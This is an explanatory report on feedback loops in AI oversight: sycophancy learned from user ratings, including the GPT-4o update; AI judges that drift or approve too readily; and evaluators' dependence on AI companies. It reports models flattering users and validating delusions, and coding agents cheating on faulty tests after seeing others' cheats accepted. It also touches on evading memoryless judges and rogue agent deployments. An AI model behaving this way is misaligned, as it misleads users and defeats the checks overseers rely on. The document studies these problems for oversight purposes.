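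One possible remedy is to tell the model during training how strict its evaluator is. The developer can then request the behaviour suited to a strict evaluator when people use the model. In an experiment in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), this reduced the rate at which models wrongly agreed with users from 47.9% to 21.6%, averaged over nine training runs. Six runs improved strongly, and three remained sycophantic. With shuffled strictness labels the rate was 47.6%, so the labels have to reflect the evaluator's actual strictness. If a company's raters became more lenient without anyone noticing, its labels would be outdated, and it would need something like anchor items to correct them.

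### People who learn a machine's bias

The clearest evidence of a lasting shift in people's own judgement comes from an experiment with faces. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) first showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked them whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

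The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new groups as sad, so the bias had grown from 3 percentage points to 15.

Next, a new set of people judged 150 groups of faces by themselves and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more groups alongside the network. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. They did so in about a third of the cases where the two answers differed.

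The important measurement is the answer participants gave before seeing the network's answer for that group of faces. These first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time, an increase of 0.84 standard deviations over their earlier judgements. This rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials with the network to 61.4% in the last. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the increase, because people who worked without the network became less biased over time.

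Noise in the human answers helps explain why the network exaggerated the bias. Glickman and Sharot trained another version on random labels, 53% of which were "sad", and it called every group sad. When labels are unrelated to the faces, always answering "sad" matches 53% of them, while answering "sad" at random 53% of the time matches only about 50%. When the labels were accurate except for a 3-point bias, the network's bias was also 3 points.

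Inconsistent scoring might therefore make it easier for AI training to exaggerate a slight preference that raters share. The comparison is imperfect because a reward model estimates how likely each choice is, so it can record a 53% preference as slight. Training the language model against that reward can still enlarge the preference, as in the earlier example of raters working under stress.

Participants who worked with other people's judgements instead of the network's didn't become more biased. When the researchers said that the network's answers came from a person, participants still picked up some of its bias, but less. Both the network's consistency and people's belief that it was a machine seem to matter. Across all the experiments, which had 1,401 participants, people often didn't realise how much the AI had influenced them. Accurate AI systems improved their judgement.

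Glickman and Sharot's participants are only a rough guide to AI raters. They saw faces for half a second, so they had little basis for rejecting the network's answer, and the researchers had told them the network was trained for the task. A rater whose job is to find faults may be more suspicious. The network had also been trained to imitate people's answers, not to win their approval.

### Flattery, trust and approval

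Sycophancy is flattering agreement, as when a model tells a user who started a quarrel that the other person was entirely to blame. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a paper on AI and mental health, summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues. In that study, sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, and increased their trust in the AI, their preference for it and their dependence on it. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which models validated users more often than human judges of the same situations did.

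If flattery increases trust, users may check a model less while rating it more highly. A developer who trains on those ratings could not tell from them that users' trust had become badly calibrated.

Real conversations show a similar pattern, although the evidence is limited. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from a week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values.

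Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

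Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. But when users had made judgements or taken actions against their own values, approval was well below average, and many of those users expressed regret. Users seem to have marked conversations down only for harm they noticed.

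These results don't show that flattery caused the higher ratings. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more candid reply. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

The classifier's accuracy is also uncertain. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate, severe). That is a lenient test, because a classifier that always output "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

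Sharma and colleagues also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a person's judgement over time. Their definition of disempowerment concerns what happens to someone in a particular situation, not whether the person has become worse at judging. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during the year, especially from about June 2025, but users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or a different group of people may have started leaving ratings.

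The researchers then tested whether a reward model would favour such answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had a reward model pick the best from samples of increasing size. A larger sample gives the reward model more influence over the result. Selection by the reward model barely changed the share of disempowering replies, even with larger samples. The reward model, which Anthropic had trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, didn't strongly favour disempowering replies, as users' ratings might have suggested it would, but it didn't screen them out. The grading was noisy enough to hide a small effect.

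### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In at least one case, a developer used users' ratings directly in training, and the resulting model was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the 24–25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the use of memory, and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

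The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it.

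OpenAI released the update because users responded well to it, and later called the decision "the wrong call". According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, employees said that users were more likely to return daily to this version, which staff called HH. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says that management prioritized engagement.

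The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs up, then used thumbs up as one measure of whether the training had worked. The expert testers had a more independent standard, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave and discourages sycophancy.

On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce its sycophancy, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. The Decoder reports that the restored version also had problems with sycophancy.

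In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised changes to training and to the model's standing instructions. In a later, fuller account, it said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight, even when user trials looked good, and to consider an early trial for volunteers. It didn't promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it described as "often useful".

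The case is good evidence that a company can miss sycophancy by relying on users' approval. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs ratings caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI published only an early assessment and no comparison with the same update without that reward. It also doesn't show a lasting change in users' standards, since the public complained within days.

### The lock-in hypothesis

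A slower loop could be harder to notice. Models might learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority, and then learn them again from people who have become more certain of them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests this could eventually entrench false beliefs in a whole population.

In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 users all try to estimate an unknown number. Users make their own noisy measurements, and the AI combines their beliefs and reports the result to them. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and users give the AI's report a weight of λ₂. The report already contains the users' earlier beliefs, but they treat it as new evidence, so they count the same evidence again.

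Each trip from users to the AI and back multiplies the weight of the old evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If there are 100 users, λ₁ is 0.1 and λ₂ is 0.2, this factor is about 2, so the old evidence roughly doubles in weight on every trip, too fast for new measurements to correct it. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group becomes certain of a wrong value whenever the factor is greater than 1, and that its estimates approach the truth otherwise.

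But the theorem doesn't specify the size of the group's error. If 100 users make independent errors, the AI largely averages them out, and the error the group locks in may be only about a tenth of one person's. A large error is more likely if the users share a bias. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's condition is easy to meet with millions of users unless people trust each source less as the group grows. Real AI systems can also learn from sources other than their users' beliefs, and people can check facts elsewhere.

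Qiu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI language model, to simulate how opinions change on four disputed questions, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The model played 100 people and an authority that read their opinions and reported a combined view, which the simulated people used to revise their own. On all four questions, opinions moved towards an extreme, ending near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

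This shows one way that a feedback loop could reduce disagreement, but real people may respond differently. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and no new evidence arrived to challenge the shared opinion. GPT-4.1-Nano played both the people and the authority, so the agreement may partly reflect how the model responds to its own output.

### Evidence from real users

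Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI models over about a year. They arranged the concepts in the conversations into a tree, with related ones on nearby branches, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. Their main analysis covered the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages.

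The researchers expected diversity to fall over time. It fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. They also expected the trend to turn downwards whenever a new model version arrived, and on their main measure it did at all three version changes they could study. Other measures gave less consistent results.

An analysis of the most active 1% of users tested whether individuals had changed, controlling for each person's identity and other factors. All six measures pointed towards lower diversity after version changes, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

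A change in trend when a new version arrives suggests that the version mattered, but doesn't show why. The new version may have been better at certain tasks, so people used it for a narrower range of work. The data also don't show that the version had learned from these users' changed beliefs, which the lock-in hypothesis requires. Qiu and colleagues call the results early-stage evidence and recommend randomised experiments.

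Diversity of subject is also different from diversity of opinion. People who all discuss abortion might disagree completely, while people who discuss many different subjects might share the same outlook. The measure also can't show whether anyone's beliefs are false.

### Which links have evidence

The full loop requires that people approve of outputs that mislead or change them, that training makes such outputs more common, and that the changed people's judgements then alter a later model. The evidence is strongest for the early steps and for the effects of models on people.

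| Link | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| People approve of some misleading or flattering outputs | Wrong answers approved in Wen and colleagues; user ratings in Sharma and colleagues | How often this happens in ordinary use |
| Training on approval makes these outputs more common | Wen and colleagues; OpenAI's GPT-4o update | The reading result is disputed, and OpenAI didn't isolate the cause |
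| Exposure changes people's own judgement | Glickman and Sharot | Whether professional AI raters change in the same way |
| Changed people give different training judgements | Indirect evidence from Glickman and Sharot | Nobody in these studies collected ratings of AI answers before and after such a change |
| Those judgements change a later model | No direct evidence in these studies | Whether the effect would grow, fade or disappear |

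Glickman and Sharot's experiment comes closest to covering the last two links, because the answers people gave after working with the network were the same kind of data it had been trained on. Researchers could train a second network on those answers and check whether it was more biased than the first. They could then have new people work with the second network to see whether the bias kept growing.

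For language models, researchers could build on the earlier idea of randomly assigning raters to different models. Two such groups would then compare the same new answers, and the researchers would train a reward model on each group's choices and use each reward model to train a copy of the same language model. They would need to repeat the training several times to separate the raters' influence from ordinary variation between runs. If the resulting models differed consistently, the experiment would show that one model had affected the next through the people who judged it.

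## AI systems as judges of other AI systems

An AI judge is a model that scores or approves the work of another model. Its weights stay the same no matter how many answers it reads, and it doesn't get tired during a long shift or lose practice, so it might seem to avoid the problems of human overseers. Many companies already use AI judges. One example is Anthropic's command classifier.

A fixed model can still give different verdicts on the same answer, because models generate text partly at random. Averaging several runs reduces this noise. Lasting changes can occur when a company or its supplier replaces the judge with a newer version, when people rewrite its instructions after seeing its verdicts, or when the judge processes text that alters its next verdict.

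### Replacing the judge

MagicSchool makes AI tools for teachers and pupils, and uses AI judges to look for faults in what those tools write. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a supplier upgraded the model behind the judge of factual accuracy, the share of answers that passed fell from 97% to 11% in a single day. The team had to investigate before it could confirm that the answers themselves hadn't got worse. Human examination markers, by contrast, typically drift by a fraction of a mark over several weeks. A fall as large as MagicSchool's is easy to notice, but a fall to 95% might have been mistaken for a slight decline in the product.

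A newer model isn't necessarily a better judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored proposals written by an AI model. The test used 92 pairs in which one researcher confidently preferred one proposal by at least two points out of five. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models at agentic tasks.

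Opus 5, the newer model, did worse than Fable 5 in this case. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the difference doesn't show that models are getting worse at judging research. But the results give a company no reason to assume that upgrading its judge will improve the verdicts.

The human preferences are also not very reliable. The schedule in *TASTE* gave the researchers about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Before discussing the proposals, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so a model that disagrees with them may sometimes be right.

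A judge can also change while its version number stays the same. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 scored 48% at low reasoning effort and 60% at maximum effort. A company that lowers this setting to save money is in effect using a different judge.

### Rewriting the judge's instructions

People who write a judge's instructions are susceptible to criteria drift, and the judge will apply their new criteria to every answer it reads. MagicSchool rewrote its judges' instructions because the judges raised too many false alarms. When a second AI model re-examined 140,000 reported failures from six months of evaluations, it confirmed only 6% of them. The second model could have been too lenient, but the analysts reading the flags also spent much of their time on cases that needed no action.

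The team has 21 judges, each of which looks for one kind of fault, and it changed them in three ways. It chose a model for each judge separately. It softened many of the rubrics, which are the written instructions for what counts as a failure. For example, it told a judge to pass anything debatable or any fault that didn't dominate the answer. For most judges, it also required a unanimous panel, in which the same model reads the answer up to five times and flags it only if every run fails it.

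On a set of 2,482 invented test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number the team confirmed as real faults rose from 24 to 43. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, rose from 0.6% to 49%, so an analyst now has to read about two flags to find a real fault, down from about 167.

This is a large practical gain, but the two precision figures aren't strictly comparable. The team checked the old flags with fixed rules as well as human assessment, but checked all the new ones by hand. It had also tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases. And 30 of the 43 confirmed faults were answers that were cut off or badly formed, so the result is weaker evidence about harder judgements of safety or teaching.

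Whether a flag is a false alarm also depends on the standard. The judge that checks for shallow answers used to flag 54.7% of the test cases and now flags 0.12%, or about three. The team considered nearly all the old flags mistaken. Someone who wanted more depth might have called some of the flagged answers minor failures, but under the new rubric the judge is supposed to ignore minor failures.

### What the severe cases can show

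To check that the softer judges still worked, the team wrote 570 examples of severe failures, between 12 and 79 for each judge. The judges caught all of them. This is good evidence that they can still recognise blatant faults, although for the judge with only 12 examples, the result is consistent with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%.

Rohlfs and colleagues removed borderline examples from the set, and they acknowledge that it doesn't measure performance on moderate cases. A judge could miss every mild failure and still score 100%, so the set can't be used to estimate how many milder failures the judges now miss.

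Panels that must be unanimous to flag a failure are likely to miss milder ones. If a single run flags a blatant failure 99% of the time, five independent runs will all flag it about 95% of the time (0.99⁵). If a single run flags a milder failure 60% of the time, all five will flag it only about 8% of the time. Requiring unanimity removes false alarms because judges tend to disagree about them from run to run, but judges may disagree about mild failures too.

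MagicSchool might reasonably accept this, since its analysts have limited time and separate systems moderate live conversations. But if the next model gave slightly misleading answers twice as often, the number of flags might barely change. The company could watch for this by having people read a random sample of the answers that passed and some of the split verdicts it already records. It could also add mild and moderate failures to the test set and report the catch rate for each level of severity. Running the old rubric on a small sample every month would show how much of any later improvement came from the softer standard.

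### What the judge has just read

A language model's verdict depends on its weights and on its context, the text in front of it. In TASTE, swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability that a model gave to preferring one of them by up to 25 percentage points. A company can ask for both orders and average the results. Scoring fifty answers in one conversation might also produce the contrast or assimilation seen in essay markers, but swapping the order within a pair doesn't test for that.

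Stronger evidence that context can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights comes from agents that were doing work rather than judging it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

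The effect varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) describes a small informal test with a similar result, in which none of 200 Claude Code runs copied an approved cheat planted in a project, though none removed it either.

One of Vaid's experiments included an AI reviewer that judged the agents' code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 workers cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test. The experiment measured how verdicts affected workers, not whether a reviewer becomes more lenient after reading earlier approvals. A researcher could test this by giving one group of reviewers a history of approved cheats and another a history of rejected ones, then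 showing both groups the same new cheat.

If judges do change this way, an AI judge has an advantage over a human rater, because a company can erase the AI's memory of what it has read. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Starting the judge afresh for each answer should therefore remove most of any such effect. But a judge with no memory can't notice a pattern across several actions, such as an agent leaking a file in small pieces.

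### Judges that approve too readily

Unlike MagicSchool's judges, which flagged too much, other AI judges flag too little. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues had 14 models judge AI-written feedback on pupils' faulty programs and compared their verdicts with human experts'. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. These models are now old, and Vaid's reviewer shows that a judge can be strict when it has a clear rule to enforce.

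A lenient judge can look accurate when most answers are good, as Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, notes in an account of Google's advice on testing judges. It is also insensitive to change. Jain and colleagues write the share of answers that a judge approves as

P = g·v⁺ + (1 − g)(1 − v⁻)

where g is the share of answers that are valid, v⁺ is the share of valid answers the judge accepts, and v⁻ is the share of invalid ones it catches. Suppose v⁺ is 96% and v⁻ is 25%. If 92% of a model's answers are valid, the judge approves 94.3%. If the next model is much worse and only 80% are valid, the judge still approves 91.8%.

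A company that knows v⁺ and v⁻ from a sample of human-checked answers can estimate g from P. With this method, Jain and colleagues estimated the share of valid feedback to within 1.2 percentage points. In the example, though, a one-point error in the approval rate produces an error of almost five points in the estimate of g, because approval rates change so little with quality.

They also tried a rule that rejects feedback if any 4 of the 14 judges object. This caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote. The rule is nearly the opposite of MagicSchool's unanimous panel. Letting a few judges reject an answer helps when judges miss real faults, while requiring them all to agree helps when they keep raising false alarms. A company has to measure both kinds of error to know which rule it needs.

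Google also warns that judges may overrate their own answers and those of related models. *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of legal writing at the level expected of magistrates, found little sign of judges favouring themselves. Four judges scored their own answers an average of only 0.09 points higher than the other three judges did. The largest gap was 0.62, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but it gave the top score to 19 of 23 models, so it seems to have been lenient in general. However, giving nearly every model top marks leaves a judge little room to favour itself, and the comparison wasn't designed to detect favouritism towards other models from the same company. This limitation matters if a company upgrades its product and its judge to the same new family of models at once.

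### Judges tuned to match human raters

Companies usually compare an AI judge's ratings with human ratings, and may adjust its instructions or retrain it until the two agree. When the human raters' standards change, the judge's then change too. Suppose raters reject 30 of every 100 unsourced answers in January, but only 10 of 100 similar answers in June. If the company retunes the judge each month, its agreement with the raters might stay at 90% while both become more lenient.

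If the company leaves the judge alone, the judge will keep something close to the January standard and disagree with the raters more often by June. By the usual check, the judge would then look faulty, and the company might change it to match the raters' new leniency. Before changing the judge, the company could have the raters score anchor items again to see whose standard had shifted.

AI judges may copy people's individual quirks as well as their standards. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of researchers' preferences, the models often used simple shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. This raised some models' scores but not others'.

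### Frozen reference judges

One remedy is to run a frozen reference judge, a copy of the old judge with the same instructions and settings, alongside the new one. When MagicSchool upgraded, a frozen copy would have kept passing about 97% of answers, and the team would have known almost at once that the judge had changed. Freezing a judge also preserves its errors, so one that was too lenient in January will be just as lenient in June.

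In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) propose a checklist that would help with the record-keeping. It covers the judge's version, the date of access, any changes to the criteria after tuning, plans for maintaining or retiring the judge, and whether the model is proprietary. The last item matters for freezing because a supplier can withdraw a proprietary model, whereas a company can store its own copy of a model with downloadable weights.

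Even an AI judge that never changes becomes outdated. If its training data ends in January, it may mark a correct answer about a March election as false. A judge chosen to grade short chatbot replies may not be able to follow an agent through 300 commands. And if developers train models on its verdicts, the models may learn which errors it misses.

That last problem can make a frozen judge misleading. Suppose only 80% of the new model's answers are valid, as before, but its errors are more convincing, so the judge catches 10% of them instead of 25%. The judge approves 94.8% of answers, slightly more than it did when 92% were valid. A company that still used the old error rates to correct this figure would estimate that 94% were valid. Jain and colleagues' method assumes that a judge's error rates stay stable from one model to the next, and training against the judge can easily break that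 assumption.

A company should avoid training on the verdicts of its reference judge, and have people check a fresh sample of answers whenever the product model changes. When it replaces the reference judge, it can run the old and new ones on the same outputs for a while and have people examine the cases where they disagree. Each replacement will add some error to comparisons over time. If a typical error is 1 point and the errors are independent, nine replacements will add about 3 points. Comparing the newest judge directly with the oldest would avoid this build-up, as long as the oldest can still interpret the outputs it is judging.

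## Evaluators who depend on the companies they evaluate

A company can store an AI judge and run it again unchanged next year. An outside evaluator, by contrast, employs people who need salaries, permission to test the next model and sometimes a new job, and the company they evaluate may be able to provide all three. *Evaluator capture* occurs when an evaluator's findings or standards shift towards the interests of the company it evaluates.

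An evaluator whose findings shift still knows that a model did badly on a test but leaves the result out or softens the wording, while one whose standards shift no longer thinks the model did badly. A shift in standards is harder to catch because the evaluator would sincerely deny it, as a rater who had slid from 10 to 8 might.

### Routes of influence

The most familiar form of dependence is payment. If payment biases evaluators, an evaluator should report fewer problems at companies that pay it than at companies that don't, and the fewest at its biggest client. Banning payment for favourable results wouldn't prevent this bias, because a disappointed client could still hire another evaluator the next year.

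Even evaluators who take no money from a company depend on it for access, because outsiders usually need its permission to test an unreleased model. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a republished CalMatters article, quotes California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had heard evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". If this worry affects findings, we should expect reports to get milder as an access agreement comes up for renewal.

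A company can also get milder reports by choosing which evaluators to invite back. Suppose four strict evaluators each find a serious problem in 60% of models, and four lenient ones each find one in 20%, for an average of 40%. If the company stops inviting two of the strict evaluators, the average falls to 33%, even though no evaluator has changed. Distinguishing this selection from evaluators changing their minds requires following the same evaluators over time, as it does with raters.

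An evaluator may also have to rely on information that only the company holds, such as how much of its internal AI use it monitors. This can bias even an honest evaluator's conclusions. Conclusions are likely to be more favourable when based on the company's documents than when based on the evaluator's own tests, and redactions are likely to remove more bad news than good.

The prospect of a job is harder to see. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research groups, has published a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard's employment check misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator whose sister works at the company he is evaluating and offers him a job there at four times his salary. If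 job prospects affect findings, evaluators who later join a company should have judged it more favorably in their last year as evaluators than they did before, and more favorably than colleagues who saw the same evidence and stayed.

Finally, evaluators and company staff may share an outlook because they trained together, have the same friends or worry about the same dangers. They would then agree on what to test no matter who paid for the evaluation, and people from other backgrounds would find faults that neither group had looked for. Bak-Coleman (2026) traces some of these connections in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, one of the groups Bak-Coleman examines, was OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and then worked at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support another evaluator.

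*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, which might make an evaluator harsher on a company. That outlook could still narrow what evaluators look for. For instance, they might test whether an agent can escape but neglect whether a chatbot gives bad advice about debt. A shared outlook counts as capture only if it moves the evaluator towards the company's interests, and a list of past employers can't establish that.

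### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on dependent inspectors comes from factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution had needed a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

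The system had formal safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose the certificate for an inaccurate report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, less than the researchers estimated a proper audit would cost at most plants. In interviews, auditors and people at the plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. At that price, some auditors presumably didn't take all the readings.

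All 473 eligible plants in two regions took part, and the researchers randomly moved half of them to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency made unannounced repeat visits, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a repeat check.
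- From the start of the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks.

The researchers later ordered the same repeat checks at a random sample of plants still under the old system. There, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit, compared with about 6% under the new system. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if an honest report reached the regulator.

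Some auditors worked under both systems at once. Comparing each auditor's reports under the two systems gave much the same result, so the improvement probably didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. It also suggests that the old system had changed auditors' findings but not their standards, since an auditor who reported accurately at one plant while misreporting at another knew what an accurate reading was. Changing how evaluators are paid might help less if an evaluator had sincerely come to see a dangerous result as acceptable.

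Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, where they would attract less attention than a spotless result. It would be worth checking whether AI evaluators' scores also keep landing just below the level at which a company's own release rules require stronger safeguards. If they do, somebody should repeat the tests.

The experiment made all four changes at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. AI evaluation differs from measuring smoke in several ways that affect which of the changes could be copied.

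### Ratings that borrowers pay for

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

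They also cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who compared two teams' judgements of bundled debts within a single rating agency. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. These studies are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned agencies to borrowers at random, and large clients may differ from small ones in ways that make their debts harder to rate. Still, the studies found the signs one would expect if agencies favoured the clients they depend on.

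In 2008, New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree that borrowers would pay for ratings upfront. This makes it harder for borrowers to withhold a fee after a bad rating, but they can still take their next bond to a different agency.

### Who pays AI evaluators

AI evaluators are funded in different ways. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, depends mainly on donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, but they give it access to models and large amounts of free use. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Britain's AI Security Institute is also among its funders.

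METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an earlier post that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At that time, METR was willing to accept gifts from employees of AI companies other than senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half its funding. It now refuses donations from employees of the companies building the most advanced models, which removes one possible source of conflicting incentives.

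Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, prefers to charge for its work. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price, because it thinks evaluation should become a proper industry with fair pay. It won't accept fees that depend on the outcome, or grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on its evaluation. These rules are sensible, but a client can still decide not to come back, which was the main problem in Gujarat.

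Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, falls somewhere between the two. According to its *Support us* page, most of its funding comes from grants and donations, but it also receives money from companies including Google, and it worked with OpenAI to create a mathematics benchmark.

Donations do not guarantee an evaluator's independence either. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A donor with a large holding in one developer might prefer mild findings about it, or harsh ones about its rivals. Outsiders could test whether such preferences affect findings by comparing them with the donors' investments, but only if those investments were public.

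### Access and publication terms

Some evaluators now publish the conditions they work under, which are fairly restrictive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored the models.

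The companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier agreements. But any company could leave at any time before it approved the use of its private information, and METR wouldn't disclose the departure. A reader therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part, disliked its results and left. The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

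Anthropic had earlier handled redaction in a way that is easier to check. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted versions of the risk report. An outsider who sees both can judge whether the public version leaves a false impression.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four groups would work on its premises. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that will spend six weeks there examining OpenAI's alignment tests, agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

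Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can ask for the removal of confidential material before publication, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version, and Transluce plans to report publicly which requests OpenAI refused.

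Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a larger assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while negotiating access for the larger assessment. Bauer-Kahan described this sort of pressure, and Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 can't address it.

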